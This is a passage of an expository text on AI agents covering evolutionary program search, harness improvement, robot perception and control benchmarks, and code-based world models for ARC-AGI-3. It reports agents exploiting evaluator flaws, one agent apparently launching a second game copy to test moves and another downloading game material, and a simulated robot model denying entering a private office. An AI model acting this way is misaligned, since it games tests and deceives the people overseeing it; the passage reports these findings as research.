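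In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) evolved programs to search for answers to many mathematical problems. Suppose the aim is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a four-sided loop. Each program runs for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and is scored on the best network it finds. One call to a language model is slow and takes a lot of compute, but it can produce a program that searches millions of networks using little compute.

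AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. A scheduling rule it discovered saves 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system also raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network could find a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

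AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, made an important operation in their training 23% faster, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a small form of self-improvement that made the model cheaper to train without making it more capable.

The cost depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues beat the best published result on one fairly simple problem by spending a few dollars on calls to a cheap model, though it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. The method also works outside Google, where the open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

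### What limits the search

In nearly all these systems, the model stays fixed and has to diagnose why an attempt failed. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found that this diagnosis was the bottleneck. When a cheaper model did the editing, the budget allowed more rounds of search, but the resulting harnesses were worse. Agents built on weaker models were also harder to improve, even though they have the most to gain.

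The evaluator also limits the search, which improves only what the evaluator measures. If the evaluator has a flaw, a search that keeps whatever scores highest will probably exploit it. Even a sound evaluator may give too little guidance. AlphaEvolve does best when small improvements raise the score a little, and Georgiev and colleagues report that it sometimes struggles when they don't.

Writing a good evaluator can take a lot of human work. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, but they chose problems that suited the method. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and scores that would steer AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. In such cases, people do much of the thinking when they decide what to reward.

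In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four open-source evolutionary coding agents on mathematical problems and programming contests. The most common edit adjusted the numbers in an existing program. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score, but the agents made them less often. About 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The winning program typically descended from the starting program in only four to six steps, so most of the 100 rounds in each run did not contribute to it.

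On the contest problems, the researchers could also compare the public score that guided the search with results on the contest's private tests. On one problem, two systems both improved their public scores, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

### Whether improvements carry over

Zhang et al. and Liu et al. froze their best agents and tested them with different models or tasks to check whether the search had only tuned the agents to its original test. If it had, the improvement should vanish.

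| Search | Change from the original conditions | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, on SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Darwin, on SWE-bench | o3-mini instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Darwin, on SWE-bench | Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin, on Polyglot | SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Mendel, on SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of Qwen | 45.0% | 75.0% |
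| Mendel, on Polyglot | Harder projects (SWE-bench Pro) | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Huxley, on Polyglot | Harder projects (SWE-bench Pro) | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Mendel, on Polyglot | Projects in many languages | 41.7% | 55.0% |

Most of the improvements carried over. When the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved an agent on Python tasks alone, the agent did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all of them. The first row of the table shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older model in the starting harness, yet solved three times as many tasks in the evolved one. It must already have had most of the ability it needed but been unable to use it with the original harness's crude tools.

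All of these tests involve programming, and improvements transfer less well to tasks that are not closely related. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a harness that evolved on three tasks in which an agent optimises a computer system. The harness raised the average score by 0.12 on those tasks, by 0.06 on others of the same type, and by 0.03 with a different model, but it produced no clear gain on unrelated types of task. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites similar findings by other researchers and warns that results look too good when the search and the final test share tasks.

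A harness can even make a model worse at unfamiliar tasks. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tuned one harness on three classification tasks, including predicting the charges in a criminal case, and then tried it on three new ones. The search had added a rule telling the model it could give several answers when there were many short labels to choose from, which suits criminal cases because they often involve more than one charge. One of the new tasks, identifying what a bank customer wanted, also had many short labels, but only one right answer. When a customer asked for a new card and mentioned living in the United States, the system gave two labels and scored zero.

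### New capacities, or easier use of old ones

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a better harness lets an agent solve new tasks or just makes it more reliable on tasks it could already solve. They borrowed a method that other researchers had used to ask the same question about reinforcement learning. They ran the agent on every task many times and calculated pass@k, the average chance of at least one success in k attempts. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, its pass@k on that task is

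pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. When k = 1, this is the ordinary success rate. When k is large, it shows how many tasks the agent can solve at all.

One harness can have a lower success rate than another but solve more tasks given enough attempts. Suppose that out of ten tasks, one harness lets an agent solve six, each a quarter of the time, while another lets it solve five every time. The first has a success rate of 15% and the second 50%, but with enough attempts the agent solves six tasks with the first and still five with the second.

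Something similar happened with the criminal charges. The new harness raised a small model's success rate by 25 points, to well above that of a model six times as large using the old harness. But when each model had 64 attempts per case, the small one solved 56% of the cases at least once and the large one 60%. With the old harness, the small model had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the new one, it solved 49 of these and 7 others. The 49 cases it could already solve accounted for 21 of the 25 points.

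Improving the harness barely increased the share of hard questions a small model could solve. On questions that require combining facts from different documents, the model solved 70.7% of the hard ones within 128 attempts using its original harness, and between 70.7% and 73.2% using two improved harnesses. A larger model with the original harness solved 78.0%. After the search for better harnesses was repeated with more emphasis on hard questions, the small model succeeded more often, but it still solved only 73.2% of them within 128 attempts.

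Self-extension mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but it can add new ones when it gives the agent access to information it could not reach before. In one test, the system had to find out who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question in its second search and never found the page the model needed in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for the name that had turned up in the first search. It found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The model could already read the answer from that page, so the system's new ability was finding it. On hard tasks that involved operating simulated apps, where actions also reveal new information, better harnesses raised the share solved within 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%.

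More attempts can also help in practice, if there is a way to recognise a success. AlphaEvolve may try thousands of programs, nearly all of them useless, and its evaluator picks out the one that beats the record. By Kim and colleagues' standard, the model could already produce that program, though rarely. But the result may be new to mathematics, and once someone saves the program, anyone can reuse it without repeating the search.

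In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) tested a harness by the company Poetiq that repeatedly revises a model's answers to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Such a harness still needs feedback to guide the revisions and a model with knowledge of the subject.

A system can go further if it also trains its model on what the search finds. SOAR writes programs to solve grid puzzles and then trains its language model on its own attempts. This improved the results of open models on the first ARC benchmark by up to 52%. In such a system, the model can learn from a single lucky success on a hard task and may then solve similar tasks more often. A harness that only repeats easy successes gives the model little new to learn from.

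## Perception and physical action

With a better harness, a small model found the right page and answered a question about a film. The page was text, but people learn much of what they know by looking, listening and handling things. The shop's owner might have a photograph of a paper delivery note instead of a spreadsheet, or a pile of boxes to count and move.

### How pictures and sound become tokens

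A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. In the usual design, software shrinks the picture to a size the model accepts and divides it into square patches, perhaps 16 pixels on each side. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A neural network called a vision encoder compares the patches with one another and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers in the same form the language model uses for words. The language model processes these vectors together with the words of the user's question. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. Many systems merge neighbouring patches in groups of four, which leaves 1,024 vectors, or tokens.

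Shrinking the picture loses detail. If the software reduces the photograph of the delivery note from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a digit 24 pixels tall shrinks to 6, and a 3 then looks much like an 8. Merging patches can blur the digit further. A single photograph also doesn't record how far away anything is, so the model has to infer distance from clues such as size and shadow.

Video is a series of such pictures, and most systems keep only some of them. At one frame a second and 250 tokens a frame, an hour of video takes 900,000 tokens, three and a half times the context window of Poolside's smaller model. One frame every ten seconds would fit, but the system could miss a glass falling off a table between frames. For sound, software typically cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures how strong each pitch is in each slice, and passes the result to an encoder.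 Some systems transcribe speech into text first. This saves tokens but loses tone of voice and any sound that isn't speech.

Source code reaches a model as distinct symbols, with none missing or ambiguous. With a photograph, the model has to identify the objects before it can reason about them, and a mistake at this stage produces no error message. The games of ARC-AGI-3 fall between these two cases. They are visual, but a harness can pass each board to the model as 4,096 numbers, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could interpret a photograph.

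*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in the same six everyday situations twice, once as written hypotheticals and once in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not everyday rates. The robot version also required the models to act, so poor perception may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that knows not to give a toddler a knife can fail to apply that knowledge when nobody has described the scene in words.

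### Detail, space, time and screens

Models used to be much worse at visual perception and computer use. On BLINK, a 2024 set of questions about things people see at a glance, such as which of two points is closer, people scored about 96% and the best model about 51%. On OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent operates an ordinary desktop computer, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%.

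An agent operates a computer through its screen by looking at a screenshot, giving the coordinates of a click or some text to type, and then looking at a new screenshot. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the company's videos, in which Astra formats legal documents in a word processor and navigates the Texas motor vehicle department's website. Each video shows one success, so the videos don't show how often Astra fails, but models could do little of this two years earlier. For many jobs, coding agents can avoid the screen by working on the files directly.

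Astra's three-dimensional models, which included a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission, impressed Williams most. These designs suggested that its grasp of space had improved, and people soon began connecting it to robots. RoboColiseum, a simulated robot contest, measures spatial understanding separately from other skills. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on the contest, general models beat software made specially for robots at spatial understanding and at following instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 came first among the four general models with 76.28% overall, ahead of Astra with 75.99%.

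Poor images remain a weakness. All four models did worse when the organisers added noise to the pictures or covered part of the lens. GPT-6.1 Sol's performance dropped almost four times as much as Opus 5.5's, so two models that perform similarly on clean images may differ a lot in a dusty warehouse.

One useful video skill is finding the exact moment when something happens, such as when a cup is full enough to stop pouring. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports an accuracy of 91.3% for its July 2026 model, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 20 millilitres a second, that error is about 19 millilitres, which is acceptable for a mug but too much for an espresso cup. Finding a moment is easier than following a two-hour film, which requires connecting events that are far apart.

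The RoboColiseum and Google results compare models with each other or with robot software, so they show fast progress but not how much worse the models still are than a person.

### Using a program to see better

A coding agent can make up for some of what the encoder loses. With the delivery note, it can write a few lines of Python to crop the column of prices at full resolution and enlarge it, so that each digit covers several patches instead of part of one. It can straighten the page and increase the contrast. It can also check its reading by adding up the prices. If they come to $1,334 and the printed total is $1,284, the $50 difference suggests that it read a 3 as an 8 in the tens column of some price, so it can recheck those digits.

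The same approach helps with robots. Robo-Harness K1 gives a model tools for measuring depth and the distances between objects, and for finding possible ways to grip them. Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small and fast model, succeeded at 77.8% of tasks on a simulated benchmark with these tools, while GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, managed 61.1% with only ordinary camera images. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports another comparison, in which Astra's success rate rose from 66.3% when it controlled a robot directly to 74.8% when it worked through the coding agent Codex.

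The RoboColiseum team removed such aids one at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average task took 58 minutes instead of 33. Without depth measurements, success also fell to 80%. The complete system put blocks into a box in all four layouts the team tried, but it succeeded in only two without a history of its own actions. In the other two, it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed attempt to place it.

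A program can only work with what the camera recorded, and the agent will only look more closely if it suspects a problem. An agent that is sure it has read an 8 has no reason to enlarge the digit unless a total doesn't add up. Programs are also unreliable at recognizing things that are hard to define in terms of pixels. A program that finds tomatoes by looking for red will miss green ones and may mistake a red cup for a tomato.

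Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared several ways of controlling a two-armed robot that had to select the right object. Astra, working from camera images and choosing its own movements, succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test, compared with 30% for classical control software. When Astra had to select ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time, even on an easier test. So code improved perception when it gave the model extra measurements, but worked poorly as a replacement for letting the model look at the scene. These results come from one company and one robot. Toropov suggests combining control code written by a language model with systems that learn their movements.

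Sometimes the agent sees everything it needs but doesn't know how to act on it. In RoboColiseum, a model correctly recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. It lifted the pot with both hands after being instructed to hold the handles, advice that cropping and measuring could not have supplied.

### From a decision to a movement

A robot that walks or grips needs new commands many times a second, but a large language model may take seconds to produce one. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that someone let GPT-6 Astra directly control a four-legged robot's gait at 50 commands a second, which allows 20 milliseconds for each decision, and kept it going for only five seconds.

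Most systems therefore divide the work. The language model chooses where the hand should go, and a conventional program calculates how to bend the joints, which is called inverse kinematics. For an arm with two segments of lengths L₁ and L₂ moving in a plane, the elbow angle θ that brings the hand to a point x across and y up from the shoulder satisfies

cos θ = (x² + y² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2 L₁ L₂)

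If both segments are 30 centimetres long and the target is 30 centimetres across and 30 up, the numerator is 0 and the elbow bends by 90 degrees. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time, so the language model does not need to learn it. The model still needs the target's position, and the formula does not give how hard to squeeze.

This division explains much of the variation in results. In tests before GPT-6 came out, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra a library of ready-made skills for a humanoid robot, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. In a kitchen the system had not seen before, Astra gathered up the coffee bags and threw away cartons of spoiled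 milk and juice. It also used saved images of the room to find and fetch medicine that was out of view. The researchers did no extra training for that kitchen. The library resembled Voyager's skill library in Minecraft, except that people had supplied the skills.

Some obstacles in robotics are programming problems. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees who were not roboticists to make a robot dog perform various tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do them alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot. By June 2026, Opus 4.7 working alone was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the participants had completed (Ilie, Freeman and Troy 2026, *Project Fetch*). It was good enough at coding to get past the connection problem that had stopped the earlier model. Robotics experts would have done better than these teams, however, and Ilie and colleagues say that language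 models are far from solving robotics.

### Driving a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that resembles the work of a coding agent with a memory. A general language model in a coding-agent harness controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model practises five times in different scenes. The harness then deletes everything except the files the model wrote, which may contain notes, programs or saved skills. The model is then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each with a fresh copy of those files.

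GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, Astra's score was 71.0 out of 100. Difficulty varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | What the robot had to achieve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Reach a goal without moving a package | Every model, every attempt |
| Toy piano | Play a given melody | Astra, 10 of 10 |
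| Abacus | Add a number to the one shown | Astra, 10 of 10 |
| Conveyor | Fit a part fully onto a cart | Astra, 10 of 10 |
| Dishwasher | Leave a dish resting in the rack | 5 of 90, all models together |
| Laundry | Put every piece into the machine | No model got a single piece in |

If every completed walk counted as a success, the first four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks, which also included moving a chess piece, watering plants and pouring water for coffee.

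The piano and the abacus mainly require the model to work out an answer and touch the right places in order. Unlike a piano key, which stays where it is after the robot presses it, a shirt changes shape as the fingers close on it, and part of it may be hidden underneath. For the dishwasher, the robot must hold a dish securely, turn it and let go without knocking it out of the rack. The test is good evidence that a language model can learn to use an unfamiliar body from a little practice and its own notes, but none of these models could do the laundry.

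A simulation also leaves out some difficulties. It only approximates how cloth folds and surfaces slide, its motors do not overheat, and dropping a dish does no real damage. Failures in simulation may also not match those in the real world exactly, since a simulated hand can be clumsier than a real one.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Playground also finds that robots remain slow, most tasks on real robots are unsolved, and the smartest systems cost the most to run. Toropov paid about $5 per attempt with Astra.

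### Robots in factories and laboratories

Many robot companies train a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and directly produces movements. Google DeepMind's latest is Gemini Robotics 2.5. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced it in November as the company's most capable. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, it controlled a humanoid called Apollo 2 on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each into the right container. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

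The robot worked in a real factory, with parts that lay in different positions in the bin. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the production line. But the robot did one job with rigid parts, after a few weeks of additional training, and it did not have to work out what the job was. Google DeepMind has not disclosed how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the line moved. The 96% success rate is a much stronger result if it applies to whole containers rather than single brackets. At 96% per bracket, a container that needs ten brackets would be complete only about 66% of the time.

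The model's predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, shows how narrow a skill of this kind can be. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists results from Google DeepMind's own tests, in which a robot with human-like hands unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but installed one only 36% of the time. The hand only has to grip and turn the bulb to remove it, but must first line up the thread to install it. The robot tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and used a dustpan successfully in 32%.

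General models show a similar pattern on real equipment. GPT-6 Astra, controlling a cheap robot arm, put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It succeeded in 19.6% of attempts on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot with 30 attempts at each. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had done either before, and all 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt had failed.

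The factory robot was reliable at the one job it had trained for, while Astra could attempt 16 different jobs but failed on most tries. The factory robot is the better choice for sorting brackets, but a general intelligence would need Astra's breadth.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, has argued since the 1980s that researchers should build intelligence from sensing and acting. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce animals that see and move well, and only a small fraction of that time to add language and mathematics. Brooks inferred that seeing and moving are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they exist. He built small robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors. For example, one layer avoided obstacles and another made the robot wander. Neither needed a symbolic description of the room.

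His view of language models follows from this. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him as saying, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way."

Other defenders of embodiment argue from how words get their meaning. A dictionary defines "heavy" using other words, and someone who knew only those definitions might never learn what a heavy box is like. A child learns it by trying to lift one. On this view, a language model has learned from text and a great many photographs, but it has never pushed an object to see whether it would tip over. This could explain the mistake about the toddler with the knife, though a model that simply misread the picture could make the same mistake.

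Critics usually reply that much cognitive work needs no body. An accountant who could not move could still decide which month an order belongs in, and a mathematician could still prove theorems. These examples don't fully answer Brooks, because both people would have spent years seeing, hearing or touching things before they learned their trade. Language models are a better test. They have solved open problems in mathematics without ever having a body, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning has to grow out of sensing and acting. A defender of that claim can answer that people with bodies wrote the text the models learned from, so the models inherited the benefits of human experience. That may be true, but it would mean that a machine can get those benefits from text, without a body of its own.

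The success of general models with robots challenges Brooks more directly. According to 机器之心, Astra outperformed many systems that had special training for robots, though it had none itself. If language and pictures were irrelevant to the hard problems of robotics, a better language model should not have made robots better. Brooks could reply that the hard part was in the controllers beneath the model. That reply fits HomeBody, where people supplied the walking and grasping, better than it fits Ember-0, where the robot's success rate doubled from one version of Astra to the next.

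His argument about hands is stronger. Astra failed with the puzzle piece and the laundry, where success depends on contact that a camera sees poorly because the hand blocks its view. But the designer of a set of challenges for humanoid robots told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both by sight alone, after training on many recordings of a person operating the robot by remote control. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

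Whether limits in perception and physical action count against a coding agent depends partly on the definition of general intelligence. A definition that covers only cognitive tasks excludes folding laundry but still includes reading a crumpled delivery note, following a demonstration and noticing that a shelf is about to collapse, because people do these with their eyes and judgement.

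## World models, learned and written as code

A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen if nobody does anything and what will happen if someone takes a particular action. A person needs the first kind of prediction to notice that a shelf is about to collapse. To save it, they also need to predict what will happen if they take off the top box or push the shelf against the wall. In its simplest form, a world model takes the current state of things and an action, and gives the next state or a probability for each possible next state.

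An agent with a world model can compare plans without carrying them out. If four actions are possible at each step, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 five-step plans. The agent can run them all in the model, then carry out the one that ends best. This helps most when failed trials do damage, as when a robot drops a dish, or when extra moves are penalized, as in the games of ARC-AGI-3, where every unnecessary move lowers the score. But predictions can be wrong, and errors add up over a long plan, so many systems carry out just the first step or two, look at the result and plan again.

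Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term has covered models of how a state changes, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. For coding agents, the main contrast is between neural networks trained on video or play to make predictions and programs that an agent writes to simulate its surroundings.

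### Learning to predict from video and play

The modern use of the term goes back to *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their system for a racing game had three parts. One neural network compressed each picture into 32 numbers. A second network, trained on 10,000 recordings of random driving, predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the driver's action. A very small controller steered the car, using the compressed picture and the predictor's internal state.

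Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller for a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, entirely inside the predictor's simulation of the game. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, but it did not work in the real game. Making the predictions more random fixed this, because the controller could no longer rely on any one flaw. The same problem affects every later system that plans or trains inside a model, because a search for the best result also finds the model's mistakes.

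Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It learned by predicting an abstract description of hidden parts of a video rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. Meta then trained it on 62 hours of robot recordings so that it would learn how actions change a scene. Given a picture of the desired result, a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory could use the model to compare possible movements and choose the one predicted to bring it closest to that result. The arm moved cups to the right place in about 80% of attempts and boxes in about 65%.

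Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system from the same year, learned to play Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It trained by practising inside its own world model, without playing the real game. It was the first system to obtain diamonds this way, though it succeeded in under 1% of attempts. Obtaining diamonds can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk through at 24 frames a second. When it came out in August 2025, it could keep a scene consistent for a few minutes, and its memory of what it had shown lasted about a minute.

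These systems can work directly from images, without a description in words or symbols. But they need a lot of data, and a player in an unfamiliar game may have seen only 30 moves. The cause of a wrong prediction is also spread over millions or billions of parameters, so nobody can find the mistaken rule and correct it.

### Writing the simulator

A programmer who watched those 30 moves might write down the rules instead. If the player's piece slides across blue cells until it hits something, a few lines of code can repeat the move while the next cell is blue and empty. The rule applies to every arrangement of blue cells, including ones the programmer has never seen, and one wrong prediction shows that it contains a mistake.

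WorldCoder, a 2024 system by Tang, Key and Ellis, used a language model to write a Python model of an environment from its experience there. It revised the program when the program did not match that experience, and used it to plan. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes several successors. TheoryCoder combines Python rules with high-level actions that people supply, and PoE-World combines many small programs so that it can also model chance.

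Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, brought the approach to ARC-AGI-3. His agent was OpenAI's Codex with some extra programs, and it worked in a loop:

1. The agent writes a simulator in Python. Its parts work out the state of the game from the first picture of a level, predict how each move changes that state, draw the result as a grid, and search for plans.
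2. A checking program replays the recorded moves in the simulator and compares its predictions with what the game really showed.
3. Where they differ, the agent looks for the mistaken rule, repairs it and runs the check again.
4. From time to time, software outside the agent tells it to simplify. Two special cases, such as a red door that opens for a red key and a blue door that opens for a blue one, might become one rule about matching colours.
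5. The agent searches the simulator for a series of moves that completes the level.
6. Another program makes those moves in the real game, one at a time. If the game ever differs from the prediction, it stops, and the agent goes back to repairing the simulator.

The simplification step is there because many programs fit a short history. A program that lists every past move and its result would pass the check but could not predict the result of a new move. Simpler rules are more likely to hold on the next level.

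With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58.12% on the 25 public games and completed 15 of them, compared with 41.29% and eight completed with the older GPT-5.4. Outages and usage limits cut short seven of the GPT-5.5 games, and Rodionov counted whatever the agent had scored by then. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 100% on several games but zero on another, where it made 1,586 moves without finishing the first level. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong model early and keeps refining it instead of looking for a different one.

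Rodionov also had to close some loopholes. In an earlier version of the test, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game and used it to try out moves that did not count. Such a copy is a perfect world model, but using one defeats the purpose of the test. Another agent seems to have identified the game and downloaded material about it. Rodionov discarded the results from that version.

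### Which parts of the loop help

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent, because the score of 58.12% does not show whether the program, the simplifying or the checking was responsible. The first version had to keep a written description of the game's rules. The second also had to maintain a working simulator, and the third added the requests to simplify. The fourth, complete version added exact checks against past observations, along with ready-made templates and tools for running them. Each version played every public game once with each model at each level of reasoning effort.

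| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Text and program | With simplifying | With simplifying and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The complete version came first every time, but at extra high effort it led the runner-up by only 0.6 points with GPT-5.4 and 1.7 with GPT-5.5. Requiring a program without checking it lowered the score in three of the four rows. Simplifying helped in three rows but hurt the weakest combination of model and effort, perhaps because an agent that barely understands a game has little worth simplifying. Using a better model with more time to reason mattered more than any of these changes. The average score of the four versions rose from 34% in the top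 row to 73% in the bottom row.

The text-only agent could still write and run short programs but did not have to maintain a simulator, so the experiment does not compare code with no code. The last column combines two changes, the checks and the templates, and Rodionov did not test the templates alone. With a single run per game, luck can also matter a lot. The complete version scored under 5% on one game with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, though it had scored 100% on the same game with GPT-5.4.

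He then ran updated versions of the text-only and complete agents with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra high effort, the complete agent finished all 183 public levels and scored 99.0%, while the text-only agent missed five levels and scored 92.3%. At maximum effort, both finished every level, and the complete agent scored 98.8% to the text-only agent's 96.0%. The complete agent took 7,758 moves and the text-only agent 10,111, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. The complete agent also used more than three times as many tokens, weighted by price. So a strong enough model could finish these games without maintaining a simulator, although using one reduced the number of moves.

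The games were public before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the models may have seen material about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark, but a model could still recognise a game from its pictures. The comparisons between versions are more informative than the scores, because every version that used the same model would have had any such advantage.

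In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit. Their harness, also called Schema, uses much the same loop but lets the agent decide when to experiment and what kind of search to use. The agent can use its simulator to plan experiments as well as solutions, searching for a way to reach a situation that would settle an open question about the rules. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with Anthropic's ordinary coding harness and 99.2% with Schema.

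They also removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested it with Claude Opus 4.8 on ten of the hardest games. The full system scored 72.9%. It scored 58.8% with prose notes instead of a program, 62.3% when it could not check its program against the whole history, and 59.2% without the planning tools. The score fell most, to 52.4%, when the agent no longer stopped after a failed prediction. In one game it assumed that it could use a refuelling station twice. It made another 42 moves after the first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

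Comparing the two studies suggests caution about Schema's largest gains. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 62.3% with Zeng and colleagues' baseline, an ordinary coding harness, and 96.7% with Schema. Rodionov's text-only agent scored 96.0% on the same games with the same model and effort. The instructions and limits differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but much of the improvement over an ordinary harness seems possible without a maintained simulator.

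Programs may have a clearer advantage when there is more to remember. MazeBench is a world of 256 connected rooms with lifts, springs, ice and 100 hidden gems. After 20,673 moves, GPT-6 Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex, at a similar cost. After about 20,000 moves, Schema's program had 2,012 lines, while a version that kept notes in prose had 6,133 lines of notes. Around move 2,600, the agent learned how sliding on ice works. Roughly 25,000 moves later, after the harness had compacted its record at least 20 times, the agent used the same rule to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze, and every prediction was correct.

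### An accurate simulator can still lose

Lehmann and colleagues built Tycho, a system in which the agent can work without a simulator, write its own, or ask a second agent to build one. In a fourth arrangement, the harness triggers a repair whenever the simulator makes a mistake. They tested all four arrangements with Claude Opus 4.8.

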